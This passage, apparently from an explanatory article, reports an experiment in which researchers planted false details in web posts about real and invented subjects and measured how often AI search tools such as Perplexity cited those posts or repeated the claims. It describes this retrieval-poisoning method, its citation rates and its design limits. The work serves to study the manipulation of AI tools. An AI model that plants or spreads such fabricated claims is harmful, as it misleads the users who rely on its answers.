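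ChatGPT had written the first drafts, so its seven citations form a loop of sorts. But people supplied the false details and edited the text, and the experiment ended after one pass. To test for amplification, the researchers would have had to publish the tools' new answers, ask again and check whether the claims became more common. With invented subjects, they could also have had a control group, by publishing the answers about only half of the subjects.

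The tools used posts on the other two subjects much less often. Among the four in the table, only Perplexity cited a post about junior programmers, in 11% of its answers, and none cited the keyboard posts. Existing online discussion of the programmers question may have kept the new posts out, but the researchers changed the subject, the amount of competition and the type of question all at once, so the cause is uncertain. They also tried ten more invented subjects, with one post on each of three sites. For nine of the ten, at least one tool cited a post or repeated a planted detail.
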